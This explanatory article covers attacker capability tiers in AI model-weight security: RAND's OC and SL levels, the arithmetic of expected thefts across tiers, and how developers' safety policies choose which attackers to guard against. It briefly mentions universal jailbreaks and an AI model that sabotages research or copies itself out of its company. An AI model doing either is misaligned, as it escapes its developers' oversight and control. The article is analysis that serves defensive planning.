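# Attacker capability tiers in AI weight security and misuse studies, and whether probabilities can be put on them

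## What an attacker tier is and what a probability over tiers means

An attacker tier is a class of attackers with roughly the same means. Security planners use tiers to describe who might break into a network, sabotage a power plant or build a weapon. A typical scheme runs from lone hobbyists through criminal groups to the intelligence services of a few powerful states. Any such person, group or state is called a *threat actor*. In AI, developers use tiers to decide how well to guard a model against theft, and researchers use them to ask how much a model helps people who want to do harm.

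People use numbers for both purposes, and the numbers are easy to confuse. "The probability of a state attacker" might mean the share of attackers that are states, the share of break-in attempts that states make, or the share of successful break-ins that states carry out. With ordinary-looking inputs, these shares can be 0.8%, 0.1% and 83%.

### Why planners sort attackers into tiers

A tier describes an attacker's capabilities without naming the attacker. The alternative is a list of known enemies, with a defence against each. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, argued that such lists had stopped working. The number of hostile groups kept growing, and a planner who prepares for whichever group is in the news prepares for little else. Governments also classify most of what they know about the more dangerous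 groups, so the owner of a power grid never sees it. With a tier, an intelligence analyst can tell the owner to expect an attacker with tens of skilled staff and some months to prepare, without revealing which group it is.

The Sandia matrix has eight levels. A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, years or decades to prepare, expert knowledge of both computers and physical systems, and the ability to place its own person inside a restricted site. A level 8 attacker is one person or a few people with novice skills and days or weeks to prepare. Duggan and colleagues left money out of the level definitions because currencies change in value and a budget is hard to translate into ability. They treated it as a multiplier that can buy knowledge or access. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, instead combines funding with expertise, staff, access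 and infrastructure in one scale of five categories, OC1 to OC5.

Combining so many attributes into one ranking produces some odd results. In the Sandia matrix, where lower numbers mean higher ranks, a level 7 attacker has more people and more time to prepare than a level 6 attacker but ranks lower because it knows less. Level 3 attackers are better with computers than level 2 attackers, who have more time and know more about physical systems, so the two might well be in the wrong order for a purely digital theft. RAND concedes the general point and describes its categories as thresholds along a continuum. Any probability assigned to a tier therefore depends partly on where someone chose to set the boundaries.

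An attack's tier also depends on whether the scale classifies operations or actors. RAND's categories describe operations, and a rich state can run a cheap operation. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the research group GovAI, needed classes of actor instead, so they placed each actor by the most demanding operation it can manage. A low-effort phishing email from a major intelligence service is therefore a low-tier attack under RAND's convention but an attack by a top-tier actor under theirs. The number of attackers can also be unclear. Duggan and colleagues judged that a high-level threat could have mounted the 2007 attacks on Estonian government and bank websites, but only by assuming that a single organisation was responsible. If several groups had acted separately, each would have needed its own assessment.

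### Ability and willingness

An attacker who could steal a model may not want to. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), written to help US officials distribute homeland-security grants, treats a threat as existing only when a person or organisation has both intent and capability. *Willingness* is the probability that an actor able to carry out an attack would choose to do so.

Capability and willingness do not always go together. Halstead and Righetti point out that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly released computer worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine), some of which infected tens of millions of systems. Security then improved, and low-skilled attackers mostly dropped out. Many of their successors would probably still be willing to release worms but lack the ability. Some states already have the ability to launch a destructive worm but have reasons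 not to.

Some tier schemes combine capability with willingness to attack. The Sandia levels include an attacker's determination, so a level 1 threat is by definition highly committed. That suits a warning system, but it makes the levels awkward to use in a calculation that has a separate term for willingness.

A probability of willingness can also mislead if it is unclear whether it applies to one actor or to the whole tier. Halstead and Righetti defined it for the tier, as the probability that at least one member would be willing to attack if able, so it depends on how many actors the tier contains. If each actor independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is about 63% among 10,000 hackers but 0.05% among five states. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge the problem in a footnote, where they say that a separate factor for the number of actors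 might have been preferable.

### Stolen weights and assisted attackers

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are worth stealing because nearly all the expensive work goes into producing them. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023, while running such a model cost less than half a cent for every 750 words or so. A thief pays only the running costs. Anyone with a copy can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Tiers help the people guarding weights decide which attackers a given set of defences should be able to stop.

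The second use concerns people who ask the model for help without stealing anything. *Uplift* is how much an AI model changes what a person or group can do. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) say a model uplifts beginners in biology if they perform better with it than with internet resources alone. Tiers matter here because the same model may help a novice a great deal and a state laboratory hardly at all, or the reverse.

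Uplift is measured against a *baseline*, the risk or success rate without the AI assistance under study, and researchers choose different baselines. Zhang and colleagues use a person with internet access. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI. Halstead and Righetti assume that AI stops improving, so attackers can still use existing models. A claim that AI "triples the risk" means something different under each baseline, and under the last it excludes any risk that today's models have already added.

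### From tiers to a number

A model's abilities alone do not settle how dangerous it is. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the US standards agency, attributes misuse risk partly to the motivations, resources and constraints of the people who might misuse a model. Murray and colleagues, who work at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, turn that thought into arithmetic. They multiply the number of actors who carry out a kind of attack by the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Leaving damage aside for a moment and adding up over tiers gives:

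**expected successful attacks per year = sum over tiers of (number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success per attempt)**

The first two factors account for willingness, since only actors who choose to attack make attempts. Expected harm is found by multiplying each tier's term by the harm a typical success in that tier causes, then adding the results. The multiplication comes before the addition because a criminal who steals a model to sell it and a state that steals one for its own weapons programme may do very different damage.

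As an invented example, suppose 500 amateurs and five criminal groups each try to steal a company's weights twice a year, and four states each try once every four years.

| Tier | Actors | Attempts per year | Chance per attempt | Expected successes per year | Share of actors | Share of attempts | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 500 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 98.2% | 98.9% | 2.8% |
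| Criminal groups | 5 | 10 | 1 in 200 | 0.05 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 13.9% |
| States | 4 | 1 | 3 in 10 | 0.30 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 83.3% |
| All | 509 | 1,011 | 0.036% on average | 0.36 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each of the last three columns is a *distribution over tiers*, a set of probabilities that sum to one. Each gives a figure that could accurately be called "the probability that the attacker is a state", but the columns answer different questions. Someone sorting through alerts on the company's network should expect almost all the attackers to be amateurs, while someone who learns that the weights have already been stolen should suspect a state.

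By Bayes' rule, a tier's share of successes equals its share of attempts times its chance of success, divided by the average chance of success across all attempts. For states, that is 0.1% × 30% ÷ 0.036%, or about 83%. The share of attempts is not enough to calculate this, because the result here depends mostly on how much more likely states are to succeed than average.

The average success rate is also a poor guide to how good a company's defences are, because it depends mainly on how many amateurs try. Over the whole year, fewer than 4 attempts in 10,000 succeed. If amateurs made another 9,000 attempts, that rate would fall to about an eighth of what it was, while the expected number of thefts would rise from 0.36 to 0.45.

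The figure of 0.36 is an expected number of thefts in the year, not a probability. If every attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 34%. But the attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because a software flaw that lets in one amateur will often let in the next. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores are for a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success is higher where many operations are likely.

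Suppose that an AI model multiplies the amateurs' chance of success by 100 and changes nothing else. They still fail 999 times in 1,000, and a state's attempt is still 300 times more likely to succeed than an amateur's. But the amateurs' expected successes rise from 0.01 a year to 1, and the total rises from 0.36 to 1.35. The amateurs' share of expected successes goes from under 3% to about 74%. The chance of at least one theft, again assuming independence, rises to about 76%.

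Uplift to novices gets so much attention because there are so many weak attackers, and the real numbers may be more lopsided than the invented ones in the example. Halstead and Righetti, working from a small survey, estimate that there are around a million hobbyist hackers and about five states in the top class. The example probably also understates the effect by holding attempts constant. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to consider whether AI would also draw in less skilled attackers and let each attacker try more often. If the amateurs in the example doubled their attempts as well, they alone would account for two expected thefts a year.

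All of this assumes that a tier still predicts how well its members will do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of real attacks, questions whether technical sophistication is still a good sign of how much risk an actor poses. If a model can supply the skill an attacker lacks, the attacker's own skill has become a weaker guide to that risk, and tiers based on skill may need new boundaries.

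### "If they try" and "will it happen"

Each entry in the table's chance-of-success column is a *conditional claim* about how likely an attacker of that tier is to succeed if they try. A statement that the company has a 34% chance of losing its weights next year is an *overall risk claim*. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* makes the same distinction in older terms. It defines vulnerability as the probability of damage given an attack, and risk as the expected damage without assuming an attack, calculated by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences.

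Researchers can partly test a conditional claim by hiring skilled people to attack a system, or by giving novices a model and watching what they manage to do. Testing the overall claim also requires knowing how many actors are in each tier and how often they try, and a claim about harm requires an estimate of damage as well. No laboratory can measure how often actors try. RAND thought the threat term was probably the most uncertain of the three, because intelligence, history and expert judgement support only crude estimates of it, and advised treating such estimates with suspicion. It thought engineers could, in principle, study vulnerability carefully.

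In the example, if each state tries once in forty years instead of once in four, the expected number of thefts drops from 0.36 to 0.09 a year, and criminal groups replace states as the main source. None of the conditional claims in the table change. Telling the two attempt rates apart would take decades of records, even if every state operation came to light.

Much published work on tiers stops at the conditional claim, sometimes on purpose. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the five categories from weights to research know-how, calls its framework conditional because it describes the protection an insight would probably need against a given class of adversary and does not prescribe that every company adopt it. The safety policies of the large AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Murray and colleagues object that capability is only a source of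 risk, so a threshold on it does not measure the risk. They want statements of the form "an X% probability of more than $Y in cyber damage a year". Halstead and Righetti's estimate of yearly worm damage is only partly conditional. It assumes that AI has reached a particular level of hacking ability but not that anyone decides to attack, so it still needs an estimate of willingness.

Even good estimates of every factor would not quite be enough, because the factors depend on one another. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequences as a sensible way to think about terrorism, but found that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate the risk, because the three are not independent. Attackers, for example, look for weak targets. If the company in the example cut the states'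 chance of success from 3 in 10 to 1 in 10, it would prevent 0.2 thefts a year according to the formula. But states that wanted the weights badly enough might try three times as often, which would cancel the gain. Or they might give up and steal from a competitor, in which case the formula would understate the benefit to the company and overstate the benefit to the world. Game theorists model the attacker's choice directly, but they too have to start from a probability distribution over attacker types, as the planners of some airport patrols did.

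A number attached to a tier could be a share of actors, of attempts or of successes, or it could be the chance of success for someone who has already decided to try. Readers need to know which it is, and whether it came from a count, a measurement or a panel of experts. If the number is used in an overall claim about risk, they also need to know whether the underlying attempt rate is based on evidence or is an informal guess.

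## RAND's five attacker categories for the theft of model weights

RAND (2024) introduced its five categories of attack in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. People who protect AI models still use these categories, and RAND reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026. The 2024 report pairs each category with a level of security and scores, from 1 to 5, how feasible various methods of theft are for each category. The scores are rough estimates of how likely a method is to work for an attacker who tries to steal the weights. RAND does not estimate how likely an attacker from each category is to try.

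### The five categories and their security levels

RAND calls each category an *operational capacity*, or OC, and defines it by the most capable operation in it. The budget covers only that operation and excludes tools and access the attacker already had.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional skills | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or inside access | SL1 |
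| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no inside access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no inside access; or an insider with few resources but real access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | SL4 |
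| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest cyber powers | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The names in the first column are only examples of who might run such an operation. An attacker's category depends on its resources, even if the name suggests a different category. RAND assumes that each category has all the abilities of the ones below it. OC4 and OC5 staff include hackers as well as people who recruit informants or carry out physical operations.

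An operation counts as OC3 if it is about as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million, however many people it employs. One person whose AI agents could match that team would be running an OC3 operation. Better AI changes who can meet the definitions, so a count of the attackers in a category can quickly go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national effort to protect American AI, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable.

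A *security level* (SL) is the protection a system needs against the matching attacker category. For example, an SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, and an SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders. RAND described SL5 systems more cautiously, as ones that could "plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

For each level RAND also wrote a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures it thought the level would require. Each benchmark includes everything in the levels below it. A company gets much of SL1 by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and SL2 mostly means following good industry practice everywhere. At SL3 the company plans for an attacker with some unexpected access or ability by limiting how many people and programs can reach the weights. At SL4 it no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL5 it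 keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How RAND produced the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies and four had previously done so. The rest were government security officials, security specialists from industry and two experts on insider threats. Nevo and colleagues used the experts' suggestions and published sources to list 38 *attack vectors*, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, getting into buildings, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff. RAND normally looked for evidence that someone had used a method in a real attack. Without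 such evidence, it accepted a method if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts said attackers had used it in secret.

The experts estimated how feasible each method was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND then showed them provisional scores, collected their objections and held expert workshops to discuss them. Some experts offered ranges or comments instead of numbers, so RAND could not take a true average. It describes each score as a "center of mass" of expert opinion.

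This procedure makes it hard to know how much support a given score had. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong, so a score that drew no objections might reflect either wide agreement or little attention. RAND also set aside opinions that known attacks contradicted, such as a claim that a group could not do something it had already done several times. That is sensible, but it mostly pushes scores up, because the record of past attacks can prove that a method is feasible but not that it is infeasible.

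RAND required each security level to include a defence against any method that scored above 1 for the matching attacker category, so a 2 had the same effect as a 5. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only companies worried about states need defences against them. Nevo and colleagues then adjusted the lists of defences through further rounds of expert comment. A rough score is enough to decide whether a defence belongs on a list, but a risk calculation would need much more precise estimates.

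### What a score measures

RAND gave the experts a detailed definition of the chance they were estimating. It applies to a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the overall chance.

The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only the protections that almost every company has, roughly SL1. An AI company with stronger defences should therefore be harder to attack than the scores indicate. But for methods meant to defeat a particular defence, such as physically secured hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence. Two scores for the same category of attacker can therefore refer to companies with different protections.

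Each score is for the attacker in the category who would be best at that method. The score is therefore an upper bound for the category, whereas calculating expected thefts requires the average chance of success across all the category's attempts. Suppose that one crime group in ten has a 50% chance of success with some method, the other nine each have a 5% chance, and all ten try equally often. The score would be based on the 50% chance, but on average only 9.5% of attempts would succeed.

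RAND counts an attack as a success if it directly helps the thief towards the weights, even when several more steps remain. If a theft requires four steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the overall chance is only 24% if the steps are independent. But a thief who fails with one method can often try another. RAND's scores leave out the ability to chain attacks together, so converting every score to a percentage would not be enough to calculate the chance of a theft. A reader would also need to know how the steps fit together.

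The score also depends on whether attackers are willing to use a particular method. An attack counts as feasible only if the company has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk if the theft requires it. The score assumes that attackers already want the weights, so it doesn't measure how many do. A low score is ambiguous because a state may lack the means to get into a guarded building, or it may have the means but fear the consequences. If only fear is holding it back, an international crisis could make the attack much more likely without any change in the state's abilities.

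### One scale for very different attackers

Because the scale combines several resources, RAND advises readers to choose the category that fits an operation best and adjust from there. The gaps between categories differ by resource. As Halstead and Righetti note, budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold at the other two steps. If "several" means four and "years" means four years, the amount of labour rises about fivefold from OC1 to OC2 and then 30- to 40-fold at every later step. Crime syndicates are therefore closer to ordinary state operations than to lone professionals in budget, but about equally far from both in labour.

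OC3 covers both teams of ten professional hackers and disgruntled employees. An insider has much less money and expertise than such a team but may be a senior researcher with access to sensitive systems. RAND grouped them because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the necessary measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes both sets of measures.

That is a reasonable way to plan a security budget, but it makes the category hard to use for estimating probabilities. Each score reflects whichever member is best at the method, so presumably the scores for hacking describe a syndicate and the scores for methods that depend on access describe an employee. Together they describe an attacker with both a syndicate's tools and an employee's access. A syndicate could get both by recruiting an employee, but most OC3 attackers will not have both.

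OC3 attackers are just as hard to count. A company knows how many employees it has and might be able to find out how often employees steal secrets from similar companies, but neither figure would help it estimate how many crime syndicates want its weights. Halstead and Righetti left insiders out of their version of the OC3 definition. The SL2 threat model also leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

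### Disagreement about states

The experts' answers were fairly similar for OC1 to OC3 but varied much more for OC4 and OC5. They also agreed more about ordinary hacking than about physical access, supply chains or the use of human agents. They mostly agreed that the uncertainty was large for methods that work only against AI systems.

The experts disagreed most about what it would take to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to protect against every attacker, which would make the extra measures in SL4 and SL5 a waste of money. Others thought no system could ever much hinder an OC5 operation, in which case SL5 cannot exist. A "center of mass" between these positions could be a view that none of them held.

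More interviews might not settle the matter, because much of the evidence is secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND concluded that estimates based only on detected attacks would be too low. It also warned against judging a method's feasibility by its price for a single theft, because a state that has already built the tools can reuse them at little extra cost.

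### How likely is "likely"?

The definitions of SL1 to SL4 all depend on the word "likely", but none gives a percentage for it. SL2 and SL4 also require a system to stop only *most* operations in the category. The table shows how much the choice of percentage matters, assuming that operations succeed or fail independently. The last column gives the number of realistic test attacks that would all have to fail to show with 95% confidence that the system is at least as good as the first column states.

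| Chance of stopping one operation | Chance of at least one theft in ten operations | Failed test attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 75% | 94% | 11 |
| 90% | 65% | 29 |
| 99% | 10% | 299 |

Ten operations would almost certainly be enough to steal the weights from the weakest of these systems, but all ten would probably fail against the strongest. "Likely to thwart an attack" could still describe any of the systems, if "likely" can mean an even chance.

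Testing the claim becomes impractical as the attackers get stronger. A full-scale imitation of an OC3 operation could cost $1 million, so 29 of them could cost $29 million. At OC5, 29 imitations could cost $29 billion. RAND's benchmarks require companies to hire outsiders to attack their systems, and at SL4 these tests include attempts to extract the weights. Such tests are good at finding holes, because one successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a few failed attacks are not enough to tell whether a system stops 75% of attacks or 99%.

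The wording for SL5 is even harder to test. It requires only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and a theft would not clearly show that the claim was implausible.

People nevertheless use the levels as ratings. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. An inspector can check whether a company has the measures in the SL3 benchmark, but cannot tell from that whether, or how often, they would stop a crime syndicate.

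### No odds on who will attack

RAND leaves companies to decide which categories they need to worry about, and it stresses that the levels alone do not determine how much security anyone should have. The scores help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the formula for expected thefts also requires the number of actors and attempts, which the scores don't measure. Halstead and Righetti's counts of actors provide only part of this missing information.

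According to RAND's report, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The report also cites a *Washington Post* article saying that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. Its spending figures are consistent with OC5 operations being rare. North Korea allegedly spends between $400 million and $800 million on its cyber forces, which is not enough to fund one $1 billion OC5 operation in a single year.

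These figures cover every kind of target, and most of them describe what states could do. RAND's definition of OC4 is compatible with very different rates of attack on an AI company. If a state runs 100 OC4 operations a year and spreads them evenly over 1,000 attractive targets, an AI company among them should expect one every ten years on average. If the state considers model weights the most valuable target in the world, the company might face several in one year.

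The analysis also assumes that the state is foreign and wants to copy the weights secretly. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect their weights if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets at home.

### Extending the categories to research know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published by RAND in July 2026, defines five *insight security levels* for research know-how, ISL1 to ISL5. Each level is intended to stop operations from the attacker category with the same number. A company first meets a suitable security level for its weights, then adds measures to protect its know-how. The two levels can differ. The list of attack vectors grew from 38 to 44, mainly because people can give an idea away in conversation.

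RAND's main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, sensitive research is shared only with the teams that need it. At ISL5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, and each group has its own suppliers. The ISL5 benchmark also includes travel restrictions, living quarters on site and a ban on working remotely with protected ideas.

RAND collected expert opinion differently this time. Twenty specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, rated each method as feasible or not. RAND combined their answers and converted them to a five-point scale. It then compared how capable the experts thought attackers were with how effective they thought the defences were, and used the gaps to find levels that were too weak or too strong.

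A high score from this procedure may not mean the same thing as a high score in 2024, because yes-or-no answers show how many experts consider an attack feasible rather than how often they expect it to succeed. If all twenty experts thought a method was feasible but would work only 30% of the time, they could all answer yes and give it a top score.

A different panel might also have produced different scores. Experts with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether the most elaborate physical protections were worth the cost, while most of those with an intelligence background thought them essential against states. Three participants specialised in human intelligence and only one in supply-chain attacks.

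Attacker categories are less informative for the theft of know-how than one might expect. The experts judged several methods feasible even for OC1, because those methods rely on mistakes by the company and need little skill. The value of stolen know-how depends more on who the thief is than the value of stolen weights does. Weights are useful as soon as someone runs them, whereas applying a stolen training technique takes computers, data and engineers, although a thief without these could sell it.

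### A draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the highest security level, SL5, into a set of technical requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a version 0.1 draft from March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. On its official page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group predicts that without a special effort, companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research.

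The draft assumes an OC5 attacker, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues wrote the requirements as additions to a NIST catalogue of security controls, starting with those that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. The weights sit in closed-off areas within an isolated network. A physical limit on how much data can leave these areas is meant to prevent theft even if every other protection fails.

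In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations. RAND's definition was weaker, since it covered only most such operations and required only that someone could plausibly claim to thwart them. But the draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in outside data, and whether long-distance connections between sites can be made safe from states.

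The draft adds a threat that does not fit easily into RAND's categories, an AI model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the company, and treats it as a distinct kind of insider. A model has no staff or budget of its own, so a scale based on people and money gives little guidance on where to put it. The draft leaves specific defences against this threat for later versions.

The spread of RAND's scheme does not by itself show that its category boundaries are in the right places. Nevo and Henry Bradley co-wrote both RAND reports, and three of the security experts RAND thanked in 2024 are also thanked in the SL5 draft. Much of the later work adopts the original definitions without testing them. Standards bodies are now interested too. The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a July workshop on the security of AI data centres included talks on the SL5 draft and on a "RAND SL3 Standard".

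Opinion on what is technically possible has changed since 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, argues that companies can already use proven technology to build data centres that protect models from advanced states. It proposes purpose-built facilities that only run finished models. Training and research are harder to isolate, because the people doing them need to work with the weights and keep changing them.

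## The attackers that company policies and regulators plan for

RAND leaves each company to decide which attackers it needs to stop. The large AI developers make that decision in published safety policies, which set out the safeguards they will use once a model reaches a certain level of ability. These policies can draw two kinds of line. A *security line* sets which thieves a company means to keep away from its weights and which it treats as out of scope. A *misuse line* describes the people a model must not help very much unless extra safeguards are in place. A company has to describe an attacker to draw either line, but it can do so without estimating how many such attackers there are or how often they will try.

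### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard left out

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) defines the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, under which the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

| | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders without state backing | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies | About ten groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from flaws nobody has yet reported |
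| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Insiders | Employees without access to the systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and employees working for a state |

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 share a number but differ in which insiders they cover. Anthropic's ASL-3 covered only insiders who would find theft harder, while SL3 also covers those with real access to sensitive systems.

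Anthropic left states out because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, not because it thought them unlikely to attack. If the tests confirmed this, a state could steal the weights without becoming much more dangerous. That reasoning works only while the tests give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, according to James Zhang's Tsinghua University study *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

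Anthropic gave a different reason for excluding insiders. Before version 2.2, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It justified the wider exclusion by the main danger ASL-3 was meant to address, which was people with basic technical training making biological or chemical weapons. That danger involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights. That makes theft less likely, but a single employee could still put the weights on the internet, where anyone with suitable hardware could download them and run the model unguarded.

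Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It lists more demanding measures separately, as recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic cannot commit to following alone. For a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to create new biological or chemical weapons, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to withstand ordinary operations by leading cyber powers. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of such a model's uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. In 2025 it had expected a comparable threshold to require ASL-4, a standard meant to stop state-level thieves.

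Even the recommendation does not specify which states count. Anthropic bases it on the strongest plausible attackers who are "not bound by a credible governance regime". A country that joined such a regime would no longer count, even if its hacking capability were unchanged, so this part of the line depends on willingness as well as capability. For models that could automate AI research, the recommended line is much higher and covers teams backed by top-tier states, as well as the employees with the most access, including the chief executive.

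### Security lines at Google, at OpenAI and in the EU

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google adopts RAND's goals for each security level but does not promise the specific measures in RAND's benchmarks. It recommends "Security level 2+" for models that could add severe harm in biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber attacks. This level is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development and SL4 for one that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

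For hacking, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights. It still recommends only level 2+, because automated defences and changes in society could reduce the harm from a theft, and higher security would slow innovation. Anthropic had left states out of ASL-3 for a different reason, which was that they would gain little. Neither company's reasoning implies that a state is unlikely to try to steal the weights, so their choices of which attackers to defend against are not forecasts.

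OpenAI does not publicly say which class of outside attacker its security measures should stop. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and monitoring for unusual activity. The document is a public summary of a longer framework that OpenAI keeps for EU purposes, which may be more specific.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in 2025 as part of a Code of Practice, gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Providers that follow it must specify which threat actors their security measures are meant to protect against, as the security association ASIS reported. The list has to include outsiders without state backing, insiders and any other attackers the provider expects. The Code sets no minimum tier, so two companies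 with equally dangerous models could choose different attackers and both comply. It also calls for estimates of the probability and severity of harm, which providers may give in words instead of numbers.

### Whom a model must not help

Companies describe the misuse threshold mostly by the attacker's skill and education. The table shows the wording in the latest policies of six developers. Zhang collected the Meta, Microsoft and Amazon descriptions.

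| Company and date | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; for new weapons, a "well-resourced team" | No misuse threshold |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | "Novice actors" with a basic relevant technical background; for new threats, an expert | "Small organizations"; at the highest tier, a model that needs no human help |
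| Google, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No attacker described |
| Meta, April 2026 | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors"; also "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | A comparison with expert teams working for a month or more |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | A "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education; also an expert with a relevant PhD | Actors from "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
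| Amazon, February 2025 | "A non-subject matter expert" | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking |

Companies can word their thresholds similarly and still apply different tests, because they use different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google's baseline has no generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A model could cross one company's threshold but not another's purely because the baselines differ.

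In hacking, the companies concentrate on novices. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison by the industry body Frontier Model Forum of its members' policies, found that the policies generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. The Forum suggested that such attackers may gain less from AI and care more about international norms, but also that they might be the most capable of great harm. Its members have not agreed on how much uplift counts as "significant", or on whether to worry more about many novices each gaining a little or about one attacker gaining enough for a very large attack.

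AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 policy, points out that the policy's threshold for biological and chemical weapons could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with basic technical training, that is the difference between 100 people and a million. OpenAI's 2026 framework leaves this question open. Neither figure measures how many of those people want to build a weapon.

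### Labels without definitions

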